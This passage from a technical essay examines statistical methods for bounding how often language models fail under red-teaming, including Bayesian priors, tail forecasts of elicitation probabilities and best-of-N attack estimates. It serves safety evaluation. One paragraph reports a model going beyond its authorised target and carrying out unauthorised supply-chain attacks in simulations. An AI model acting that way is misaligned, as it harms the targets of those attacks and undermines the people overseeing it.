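Ming and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the ranking. For any set of scores, Gaffke's test gives evidence at least as strong as the best constant stake, even if the bettor could choose that stake after seeing the results. In their simulations, Gaffke's interval was always the narrowest. The closest theoretical alternative, an interval by Austern and Mackey that also adapts to the variance, was between 1.18 and 4.40 times as wide, although a computational shortcut probably exaggerated the gap. They also prove that Gaffke's interval can be improved by constructing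 a valid interval that is never wider and is sometimes narrower, but the gains in practice are small. According to *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, Gaffke's bound is at least as tight as any valid bound that ranks the possible samples in the same order, so a tighter one would have to rank them differently.

When all the scores are low, a bettor can match Gaffke's limit and keep the freedom to stop. With everything at stake, a score of x multiplies the capital by (1 − x)/(1 − p). The capital reaches £20 at

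p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) × G,

where G is the geometric mean of the values 1 − xᵢ. This is the one-sided version of the earlier shortcut for Bayesian interval sampling, and for the 19 severity scores it again gives 0.24. The worst of those scores, 0.29, costs the bettor only 7% of the capital at that p. Only a score of exactly 1 wipes it out, though a score of 0.99 comes close. Full stakes are therefore less reckless for mild graded scores than for passes and failures, but a team that is looking for catastrophic answers should still hold something back.

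The proof behind Gaffke's interval requires independent trials, so trials that influence one another need a different method. The SymPol interval from *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026) has a closed formula and allows some dependence, as long as each trial's mean stays the same given the results of all the others. After 300 trials with no failures, it gives 0.99%, the same as the exact limit. With one failure in 300, it gives 1.90%, compared with 1.57% for Clopper–Pearson.

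## Can prior knowledge narrow the bounds without committing to a single prior?

After 300 trials without a failure, a valid distribution-free 95% limit still allows a failure rate of about 1%. Red teams often have other evidence, such as tests of an earlier version of the same system or the record of the same safeguards in another product. Bayesian statistics can use this evidence but needs a complete prior, and good past results are compatible with many priors. One option is to keep all of those priors, as Halpern does with the possible mixes of marbles, then update each one and report the lowest and highest results.

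Suppose a coin comes up heads three times in ten tosses. A Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as adding a to the count of heads and b to the count of tails, so the expected chance of heads after the tosses is (3 + a)/(10 + a + b). With a = b = 2, this is 36%. If a and b can each be anything from 1 to 3, it ranges from 29% (a = 1, b = 3) to 43% (a = 3, b = 1). The example comes from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, which gives a range of 31% to 38%. That must be a mistake, because it excludes both of these values.

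### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

In 1996, Walley proposed a set of priors for people who know almost nothing. Each prior counts as s imaginary trials, of which a fraction t failed, so after k failures in n real trials the expected failure rate is (k + st)/(n + s). Walley fixed s and let t be anything between 0 and 1, which gives

lower = k/(n + s),
upper = (k + s)/(n + s).

After 300 passes, the upper bound is 0.33% for s = 1 and 0.66% for s = 2, the two values Walley suggested. With more than two outcomes, the bounds for each outcome have the same form. Evaluations of language models more often use a single prior. For example, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) puts one Dirichlet prior on graded answers and reports one average with a credible interval.

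With s = 1, the Dirichlet model gives the same bounds as NPI for the next trial and for at least one failure in future uses. After 300 passes, increasing s to 2 raises the upper bound on the probability of at least one failure in 100 uses from 25% to 43.7%. The two methods give different bounds for other events. If one of two trials failed, NPI puts the probability of exactly one failure in the next two uses between 16.7% and 66.7%, while the Dirichlet model with s = 1 puts it between 33.3% and 37.5%. The narrower range comes from the shape of the beta distribution, not from anything the team knows about the system.

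Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, list four disadvantages of the model. Discussants of Walley's paper had raised them, and Walley shared some of the concerns. The first is that after a single observation, the lower probability that the next one is of the same kind is 1/(1 + s), or 50% for s = 1. Under the model, a red team whose only harmful answer so far was about explosives would have to conclude that the next harmful answer has at least a 50% chance of being about explosives too.

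The other three arise because the model uses only two numbers, the count for a category and the total. Suppose a team has six harmful answers, either all about explosives or each about a different subject. A new subject should be more likely in the second case, but with s = 1 the upper probability that the next harmful answer is about a new subject is 1/7 in both. The model also gives one particular new subject, such as poisons, the same bounds as all new subjects combined.

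Coolen and Augustin offer a version of NPI without these problems. They represent the six answers as lines that divide a wheel into six slices, with the next answer equally likely to land in each slice. Each subject must occupy one unbroken stretch of the wheel. If all six answers are about explosives, only one slice can hold a new subject, so the upper probability of a new subject is 1/6. If all six answers are about different subjects, every slice could hold a new one, so the upper probability is 1. The upper probability for one particular new subject, such as poisons, is 1/6 in both cases.

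Coolen and Augustin's bounds depend on how the analyst sorts the data, which Walley wanted to avoid. In one of their examples, four observations have four different colours, and the analyst wants bounds on the probability that the next will be red or yellow. The bounds are 0% and 100% if the analyst records every colour separately, but 25% and 75% if the analyst records two as "red or yellow" and two as "other". They defend this by arguing that finer records need more data. For red-teaming, Walley's rule seems safer, because a developer could otherwise shift the bounds by merging categories of harm after seeing the results. These objections matter little when the only question is pass or fail.

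Coolen and Augustin also grant that Walley's model easily incorporates prior judgements, which NPI does not. These judgements restrict t. Suppose a team's only judgement before testing is that it expects a failure rate of at most 1%, so t is at most 0.01. With s = 1, the upper bound after 300 passes drops from 0.33% to 0.01/301, or 0.0033%.

A hundredfold improvement from such a mild statement is suspicious. A beta prior with a mean of 1% and the strength of one trial puts about 87% of its probability on failure rates below one in a million. The team never stated that belief, which comes from the choice of a beta distribution.

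### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, uses prior knowledge without committing to a single prior. The assessor states a few probabilities, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000". The method then considers every prior consistent with these statements, whatever its shape, and uses the one that gives the worst assessment of the system after the test. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive exact formulas for the worst-case probability that all future uses will succeed.

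Before any test, the worst prior consistent with the 90% statement above puts 90% of its weight on a failure rate of exactly 0.1% and 10% on a rate of 100%. The next use then fails with probability 10.1%.

After 300 passes, a rate of 100% is impossible, so weight placed there would disappear in the update. Weight placed just above 0.1% would survive but do little harm. If the 10% sits at a rate x, the chance that the next use fails is

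[0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999^300 + 0.1 × x(1 − x)^300] / [0.9 × 0.999^300 + 0.1 × (1 − x)^300].

This peaks at 0.11%, a third of NPI's upper probability, when x is 0.44%. A system with that failure rate still passes all 300 trials 26% of the time.

For the probability of at least one failure in the next 100 uses, the worst x is 0.40%, which gives an upper bound of 10.5%, compared with NPI's 25%. The worst prior changes with the claim, which is one reason Salako and Muhammad call this kind of conservatism "relative, not absolute".

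More passes cannot bring the bound for the next use below 0.1%, because the whole 90% prior probability could be at exactly that rate. NPI's upper probability falls below 0.1% after 1,000 passes.

A single failure makes the worst case much worse. The 90% probability could all be assigned to a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out. The remaining 10% could be assigned to a rate arbitrarily close to 100%. The worst-case probability that the next use succeeds is therefore 0, even if the system has also passed a million trials. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, arguing that the assessor has stated nothing that would exclude such a system. To avoid it, the assessor must divide the scale of failure rates into at least three ranges, which means also stating how likely the system is to be nearly perfect.

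Some assessors also assign a probability to the system being perfect. If a team is 90% sure that a system can never fail, then after a clean test the chance of any failure is at most 10%, however many uses follow, whereas NPI's upper probability of a failure in a million uses is 99.97%. A single failure would refute the belief that the system is perfect. That belief can be reasonable for a small program that engineers have checked line by line, but it is hard to defend for a language model that samples its answers at random.

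Salako and Muhammad also compared the worst case with a uniform prior, under which all failure rates are equally likely. They kept only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of failure rates: up to one in a million, from one in a million to one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The table shows how many trials, including failures, a system needs before the probability that its next 46 uses all succeed reaches 99%.

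| Failures so far | Uniform prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

(The rows with failures assume that engineers repair the fault but get no credit for the repair, a cautious rule from earlier work by Littlewood and Wright.)

With no failures, NPI needs 4,603 trials, almost exactly as many as the uniform prior needs. The worst case needs ten times as many because the three facts allow a prior with 99.99% of its weight at a single failure rate, about one in 4,200. A system with that rate narrowly misses the target, and it takes tens of thousands of passes to overturn a belief that strong. A set of priors can therefore give wider bounds than NPI if the assessor's statements are weak. As the assessor adds more ranges, the worst case moves towards the answer from the full prior.

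These results assume independent trials with a constant failure rate. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a large effect on the worst case. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations of language models often vary more than binomial sampling predicts.

### Sharing evidence between kinds of task

A red team that covers several categories of harm has another source of prior knowledge, since results in one category are evidence about similar ones. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses this evidence in a hierarchical model. Each group of tasks has its own success rate, and a shared distribution links the rates of related groups. The estimates for groups with little data then draw on data from the others, which statisticians call partial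 pooling. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the HiBayES software, found that ignoring such structure biased the performance estimates.

HiBayES uses one prior and produces one posterior distribution. HIP-LLM, the method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach*, keeps the hierarchy but replaces the single prior with a set of priors.

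1. The analyst sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Domains are independent, so results in one say nothing about another. Subdomains of the same domain are related.
2. Each subdomain has a success rate θ, with a beta prior. Its average, μ, and its strength in imaginary trials, ν, are the same for every subdomain in the domain.
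3. Since nobody knows μ and ν, each gets a prior of its own. For μ this is Beta(a, b), and for ν it is a gamma distribution with an average of c/d. The analyst gives a range for each of a, b, c and d.
4. Usage weights, which describe how often each kind of task occurs in practice, combine the subdomains' success rates into an overall rate, P.
5. The chance that the next m tasks all succeed is the average of P^m over the posterior. The computer repeats the calculation for many combinations of a, b, c and d, and reports the lowest and highest results.

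HiBayES has no explicit usage weights and estimates only the failure rate per task, not the chance of a run without failures.

Turning beliefs into ranges for a and b is not easy. In one example, an assessor thinks the success rate is between 80% and 90%, and the researchers suggest 8 to 18 for a and 2 to 4 for b. But the prior with a = 8 and b = 4 has an average success rate of 67%, so the set includes priors that the assessor would reject.

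The researchers tested four language models from 2024 and 2025 on two coding data sets, MBPP and DS-1000, and two reading-comprehension sets, BoolQ and RACE-H. They ran every task in a fresh session. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Data set | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| DS-1000 | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
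| BoolQ | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| RACE-H | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |

The usage weights were based on the sizes of the data sets, which gave coding 14.9% and reading 85.1%. The parameters a and b ranged from 1 to 12, and c and d from 1 to 25. The expected chance of success on the next task was between 80% and 87% for all four models, and the expected chance of completing a run of tasks without a failure fell quickly as the run grew longer. The bounds were furthest apart at around six tasks and then narrowed, because every model was almost certain to fail at least once in a long run.

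The results for GPT-4o are inconsistent. Its scores and the stated weights imply an overall success rate of about 68%, the lowest of the four, but the paper's graphs rank it second.

The usage weights can change a model's average score a great deal. GPT-4o's scores average 87% if RACE-H makes up 10% of the reading tasks and 59% if it makes up 90%. The same change lowers Sonnet 4.5's average only from 89% to 85%.

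The methods were also tested on a simulated system with a known success rate of 58.6%, using between 100 and 1,000 trials in each of four subdomains. These are the 90% intervals when every method had the correct usage weights.

| Method | 90% interval | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform priors, no pooling | 54.9% to 60.6% | 5.8 |
| Priors centred on the true rates, no pooling | 55.4% to 60.4% | 5.0 |
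| HiBayES | 54.6% to 60.1% | 5.5 |
| HIP-LLM | 54.5% to 61.0% | 6.5 |

HIP-LLM's interval is the widest because it has to cover the answers from many priors. Prior knowledge clearly narrowed the interval only when it was knowledge of the right answer, and the researchers say a badly chosen prior would remove this advantage. In a second simulation with ten times as much data, the methods gave nearly the same results. But two of the HIP-LLM medians printed for that simulation fall outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible, so those figures need checking.

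None of this tests the method on rare failures. The failure rates in the four data sets run from 9% to 58%, and even the most optimistic of the priors has a mean failure rate of about 8%. A red team would need to choose quite different ranges for a and b and justify them.

Pooling can underestimate the failure rate of a category that differs from the related ones. Suppose a team runs 50 clean trials on prompts about biological weapons, and the estimated average failure rate in related categories is 0.1%. If the team fixes the pooling strength at 100 imaginary trials, the expected failure rate for biological weapons is (0.001 × 100)/(50 + 100), or 0.07%. NPI's upper probability from the 50 trials alone is 2.0%. If the true failure rate for this category is 2%, the system would still pass all 50 trials 36% of the time, and the pooled estimate would then be 30 times too low. Letting the pooling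 strength vary over a range helps only if the range includes weak pooling.

### What a wrong prior costs

The next table shows the results of conservative Bayesian inference for several beliefs, each combined with the same 300 clean trials. The second column shows roughly how many clean trials would be needed to justify each belief, starting from a uniform prior.

| Belief before the test | Clean trials the belief is worth | Upper bound, next use fails | Upper bound, at least one failure in 100 uses |
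|---|---|---|---|
| None (NPI) | – | 0.33% | 25% |
| 10% sure the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | 110 | 0.47% | 33.9% |
| 50% sure the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 0.19% | 16.5% |
| 90% sure the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 0.11% | 10.5% |
| 90% sure the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | 23,000 | 0.023% | 2.1% |
| 99% sure the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 0.011% | 1.1% |

Suppose the system fails once in 200 uses on average. It would pass all 300 trials 22% of the time, and the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 uses would be 39%. NPI's 25% is too low in this case, but a team with the last belief in the table would report 1.1%, which is much further off.

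The clean test does very little to expose the mistake. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 97% chance of passing all 300 trials, so a clean result is only 4.4 times as likely from that system as from the worse one. Nearly all the assurance in the last row comes from the prior. Taking the worst case over a set of priors doesn't help if every prior in the set shares the same optimistic belief.

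The problem is worse if a team is completely certain that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000. Every prior in the set then gives zero weight to higher rates, so the upper bound for the next use stays at or below 0.1% even if half the trials fail. An assessor should therefore always leave some weight on high failure rates, as the 90% statement does.

The team can also use the second column to check any stated belief. Being 90% sure that the rate is at most one in 1,000 counts as much as about 2,300 clean trials, nearly eight times the size of the test. If the belief comes from that many real trials of an earlier version, and those are exchangeable with the new ones, the team would do better to add them to the sample, because NPI's upper probability after 2,600 clean trials is 0.038%, well below the 0.11% that the belief produces. If the earlier trials are not exchangeable with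 the new ones, or the belief rests on something else, such as training quality or the developers' skill, the team has to explain why that evidence should count as much as 2,300 trials.

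## When can a parametric model justify going beyond the data?

Suppose a red team measures how likely each of 1,000 prompts is to produce a harmful answer, and the highest probability it finds is one in 10,000. Under Hill's assumption, the chance that at least one of the next 90,000 prompts exceeds that value is m/(n + m), here 90,000/91,000, or 98.9%. The new highest probability could be anywhere from just above one in 10,000 to 100%, meaning a harmful answer every time. Neither NPI nor the robust posterior of Tindemans and Strbac can narrow that range.

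A parametric model supplies a rule for the part of the distribution that no test reached, for example that the upper tail forms a straight line on a suitable graph. A team can then estimate the line from its highest scores and extend it. If the rule holds, the team can use a small sample to forecast events far rarer than any in the sample, but it can't confirm from the sample alone that the rule holds that far out.

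### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues use such a rule to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n future queries. Each query is one trial, and its measurement is this probability p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The method has four steps.

1. Measure p for each of m queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities that differ by many powers of ten.
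2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of queries that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest and 10/m for the tenth.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to those ten points by least squares.
4. Extend the line until S = 1/n. The score there, −(log n + b)/a, is the forecast for the worst of n queries. (The printed formula subtracts b, which must be a slip.) Converting back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

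In the opening example, suppose the tenth-highest of the 1,000 elicitation probabilities is 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) and the highest is 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000). A real fit would use all ten points, but two show the pattern. Going from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000 halves the exponent, from −8 to −4. If the line stays straight, every further tenfold step halves it again. The forecast is therefore 10⁻², or 1%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹, or 10%, for the worst of 100,000.

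The method can't start from an ordinary pass/fail test. If a team samples one answer to each of 300 prompts and all of them pass, every estimated elicitation probability is 0 and no score is finite. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's own word-by-word probabilities, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. The alternative is to sample each query many times. At 100 answers per query, 1,000 queries require 100,000 answers, and a query whose elicitation probability is one in 10,000 will still usually show no failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a more efficient way to measure individual elicitation probabilities and suggests using the results as inputs to this forecast.

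### Why the tail might be straight

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) compares its main result to the central limit theorem. Under weak conditions, the part of a distribution above a high threshold u is close to a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest looks like. Among values above u, the share that exceed it by more than x is approximately

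(1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ),

where σ sets the scale and γ, the shape, sets how heavy the tail is. When γ is 0, the expression becomes e^(−x/σ), whose logarithm is a straight line. A positive γ makes extreme values more common than the line implies, and a negative γ puts a ceiling on them.

Jones and colleagues set γ to 0 and call their approach the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that the maximum of a large sample approaches when γ is 0. They justify this choice of γ by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's average error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power increases. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy is a good reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't establish that γ is exactly 0.

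A small change in γ makes a large difference. The three tails in this table pass through the same two points in the example, 10⁻⁸ at the top 1 in 100 and 10⁻⁴ at the top 1 in 1,000.

| Shape γ | Worst of 10,000 queries | Worst of 90,000 | Worst of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.26% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 0 (straight line) | 1.0% | 9.3% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 55% | practically 100% |

Ten scores are too few to distinguish these shapes. When γ is near 0, the standard error of its usual estimate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of observations in the tail. For k = 10 that is 0.32, larger than the differences in the table. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning* points out that k determines how much an analyst knows about the tail, and that k is usually much smaller than the sample size.

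### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and measured elicitation probabilities on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared these forecasts with those of a log-normal model, which fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

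| Queries measured | Method | Worst of 10,000 | Worst of 50,000 | Worst of 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Gumbel-tail | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 100 | Log-normal | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | Gumbel-tail | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | Log-normal | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

Over all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 (a factor of about 235) for the log-normal model. With only 100 queries, the Gumbel-tail method had a clear advantage only in the longest forecasts. The ten highest of 100 scores are the top 10%, which is probably too much of the distribution to count as its tail, while the ten highest of 1,000 are the top 1%.

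The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. In many of those misses, both the forecast and the true probability were tiny, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Underestimates give a developer false confidence, and the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

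A related test shows why the log-normal model did worse. The task was to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%, when that share is below one in m. As the number of measured queries rose from 100 to 1,000, the Gumbel-tail error fell from 0.84 to 0.76, but the log-normal error grew from 3.31 to 4.04. Averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the Gumbel-tail error but hardly changed the log-normal error, so most of the log-normal error is bias. More data makes the fit more precise in the middle of the log-normal curve, but the curve still has the wrong tail. Much of the Gumbel-tail error is noise from relying on ten points, and a real red team can't average it away because it has only one evaluation set.

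The advantage was smaller in a less adversarial test. Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and forecast the highest probability, across instructions, that the model would choose a particular answer to a multiple-choice question, such as a power-seeking one. On questions where no measured instruction made that answer more likely than not, the average error was 14 percentage points, against 18 for the log-normal model. In another experiment, they estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling and counted any answer containing a key term as harmful. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. This accuracy is useful for deciding where to test next, but it is weak support for a claim that a system is safe.

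*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that risk estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries reliably predicted the risk of the worst query in the remaining 70%. The held-out part was only 2.3 times as large as the measured part, so the result provides little evidence about how reliable forecasts would be for a hundred times as many queries.

### Repeated attempts at the same request

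Forecasting the worst of many queries depends on how high the largest elicitation probabilities go. The opposite end of the distribution matters when a determined user repeats the same request, because the share of requests that still have not produced a failure after thousands of attempts depends on how many have a failure probability very close to zero.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, call their method SABER. A trial is one automated attempt at one harmful request, and it counts as a failure if a grader judges the answer harmful. Each request has its own failure probability θ, and SABER treats these probabilities as draws from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. A request survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging over the beta distribution gives the expected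 share of requests that survive:

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ C × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β). The surviving share therefore falls as a power of N. A small α means that many requests are very hard to break, so the share falls slowly.

The analyst estimates α and β from the number of failures on each request, using the beta-binomial distribution, which allows for chance variation in those counts. The most accurate version of SABER then forecasts the share of requests that will survive N attempts by multiplying the share that survived n real attempts by (n/N)^α. If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts on each of two systems, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 25% for a system with α = 0.2 and 6% for one with α = 0.8.

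Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, for 12 combinations of attack method, model and grader. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the percentage of requests that would produce a failure within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple calculation that treats each observed failure rate as exact. The simple calculation does badly because it assumes that a request with no failures in 100 attempts will never produce one.

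The abstract gives an error of 1.66, but the introduction gives 1.25 for what it describes as the same task. The 12 individual results average 1.66, and no reported set of results for that task yields 1.25, so 1.66 is the figure to use.

Even the correct figure is not evidence about rare failures, because in ten of the 12 combinations at least 87% of requests produced a failure within 1,000 attempts, which left little room for a large error. The forecast was too low in nine of the 12. If no attempt at any request produces a failure, the observed data are most probable when every θ is 0. The fitted model then predicts no failures in any number of attempts, which is the same problem as the zero-width error bar.

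### What supports the beta model

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar beta-binomial forecast on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. Each set had 100 to 200 problems, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each problem. They fitted the model to a small part of these attempts and compared its forecasts with the rest. The model did better than a straight-line fit to the logarithm of the overall success rate, which sometimes predicted rates above 100%.

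They also explain why a power law fitted to a few attempts can mislead. Suppose the share of unsolved problems after k attempts is 0.95/k + 0.05/k^0.1. The first term accounts for most of the share early on, and the share drops from 100% after one attempt to 13.5% after ten. A power law through those two points predicts 0.24% after 1,000 attempts, and nothing in the early data suggests that this is wrong. The true share is 2.6%, because by then the second term, which shrinks more slowly, accounts for nearly all of it.

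The beta-binomial fit avoids some of these statistical problems, but it still depends on the choice of family. Kazdan and colleagues prove that as attempts per problem increase, its forecast converges to that of the best-fitting beta distribution, which they note need not be correct, so more attempts can't make up for a wrong choice of family. They also made only 10,000 attempts per problem, so they couldn't check the model for success rates below about one in 10,000.

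Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, loosen the assumption by using a mixture of up to four beta distributions, which allows several humps. From five attempts per question, they forecast two measures of performance over 60 attempts, including the chance that all 60 succeed. The average errors were 4.8 and 6.6 percentage points on two collections of mathematics problems and 1.4 on a set of science questions, compared with 13 to 15 for plugging in the observed success rates. But when at least as many attempts had been made as were being forecast, direct counting beat the mixture in every comparison. They therefore recommend the model only for forecasting more attempts than have already been made, and direct estimates otherwise.

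With five attempts per science question, the selection rule always chose a single beta distribution. A single distribution may have been enough, or five attempts may have been too few to reveal a second peak.

### Evidence of misfit

Feng and colleagues tested whether the beta distribution fitted their data. Nine of the 12 combinations passed, one was borderline and two failed. They attribute the poor fits to an excess of requests that nearly always or almost never produced a failure, which suggests two humps instead of one. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that failure probabilities across prompts were closer to log-normal, so that the exponent drifted as attempts increased. In forecasts from 100 attempts to 10,000, the beta model's error in the surviving share was 0.22 to 0.29 powers of ten, against 0.09 for Biroli's model. (Here p itself is log-normal. In the model that Jones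 and colleagues used for comparison, −log p is.)

If the exponent rises with the number of attempts, a forecast that keeps it fixed will overestimate how many requests resist every attempt, and so understate the risk. This may help explain why SABER's errors were mostly underestimates.

Passing a goodness-of-fit test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test examines only the range the data cover. Feng and colleagues describe a variant of their model in which some requests can never produce a failure. Suppose 10% of requests are of that kind in one case, and in another the same 10% fail once in 10,000 attempts. In the second case, each of those requests has a 99% chance of passing 100 attempts, so data from 100 attempts per request would look almost the same in both cases. After 100,000 attempts, none of those requests would have failed in the first case, and practically all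 of them would have failed in the second.

### What the tail model adds to Hill's assumption

Suppose the developer in the opening example wants to know whether any of the next 90,000 queries will have an elicitation probability above 50%. Hill's assumption gives a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 98.9%. The straight line, which has shape γ = 0, gives 1.7%. A shape of 0.2 gives 69%, and a shape of −0.2 gives 0 because the tail ends below 50%. All three estimates lie within Hill's bounds, and we can't tell from the ten highest scores which is right.

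The difference is just as large for the ordinary failure rate, when users sample one answer per query. Because all 1,000 elicitation probabilities are tiny, the robust posterior's 95% interval for their average has an upper limit of 0.37%, the same as for 1,000 plain passes, so the team gains nothing by measuring probabilities instead of recording single answers. The straight line uses the measured probabilities and puts the average at about six in a million, over 600 times lower. At that rate, there is a 40% chance of at least one failure in 90,000 uses.

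About 99% of that six in a million comes from queries with higher elicitation probabilities than any the team measured. The model extrapolated from ten small numbers to a range that the sample hardly covered. Forecasting models are meant to do this, but a report should not present the result as a measured failure rate.

### When extrapolation is defensible

A forecast deserves some trust if the same method has worked on held-out data at a larger scale. A team with 10,000 measured queries can fit the line to 1,000 of them and compare the forecast with the worst of the other 9,000. It should repeat this with different random splits and on several kinds of harm, since the worst of any one set is partly luck. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) builds this check into training, aiming to make an agent's worst failures easier to forecast. It splits each set of training tasks into a small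 part for fitting the forecast and a large part that stands in for deployment.

A check of this kind covers only the scale at which the team ran it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three powers of ten, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. In the example, the forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries ranges from 0.26% to 4.6% across the three shapes, while for a billion it ranges from 4.8% to near certainty. Jones and colleagues therefore understate the added uncertainty when they suggest that forecasting for billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". In a separate experiment on choosing between red-teaming models, they found that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so at longer range. Overestimating is the safer error, but this tendency is not guaranteed to persist.

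The team also needs about 100 observations in the tail to reduce the standard error of γ to 0.1. If the tail begins at the top 1%, that means measuring about 10,000 queries. The team can then estimate γ instead of setting it to 0, and give a range of forecasts. The improvements that Jones and colleagues leave to future work include uncertainty estimates and tests of which extreme-value distribution fits. Until a forecast comes with such a range, an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a reasonable guide to how far off it could be.

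The hardest condition is that the unsampled queries contain no different kind of failure. Suppose one query in 10,000 triggers a separate fault and always produces a harmful answer. A sample of 1,000 queries will miss the fault 90% of the time, and the ten highest scores will then follow the same line as before. The forecast for the worst of 90,000 queries will be 9.3%, but those queries will almost certainly include one that triggers the fault, with an elicitation probability of 100%. Holding out 9,000 queries would reveal the fault only 59% of the time.

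A better curve fit doesn't help, because the milder failures carry no information about the separate fault. The team has to argue from how the system works. It could argue, for instance, that all the failures it is forecasting are occasional lapses of the same refusal behaviour and that no input switches that behaviour off. This is difficult to defend for a language model that accepts any text. If the argument is wrong, the error biases the forecast downward, because a failure type that the sample missed can only raise the probability of the worst query.

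## What if the red-team attempts do not resemble deployment?

Every bound so far applies to trials like those the red team ran. The deployment distribution, the mix of inputs a system receives in use, can be very different.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it reported results from a new test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. But the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in a different set of simulations. Both results can be right, because a failure rate depends on the inputs as well as the system. A 9 September revision of the model's technical report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System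 Card* (2026), had already warned that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Suppose a system always fails on prompts of more than 10,000 words and never on shorter ones. The red team's procedure produces a prompt that long once in 100,000 draws, so 300 trials have a 99.7% chance of showing no failures. If they show none, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.99%, which is correct for prompts drawn that way. But if a law firm uses the system to summarise contracts, and 99% of its prompts exceed 10,000 words, the system will fail on 99% of the firm's prompts.

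Kaur makes this argument in general form. The inputs that cause failures can be arbitrarily rare in testing and make up nearly all of deployment, so a test with no failures does not bound the failure rate in deployment unless some assumption links testing to deployment. NPI needs such an assumption too, because it treats the next use as exchangeable with the trials. Datta and colleagues describe a similar problem in conformal prediction, where a rule calibrated on one mix of inputs can perform differently on another even if the system responds to each input as before.

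### Capping the mismatch

The simplest linking assumption caps how much more common any input can be in deployment than in testing. Let Q(x) be the probability of input x in testing, P(x) its probability in deployment, and h(x) the chance that the system fails on it. If P(x) is never more than c × Q(x), then

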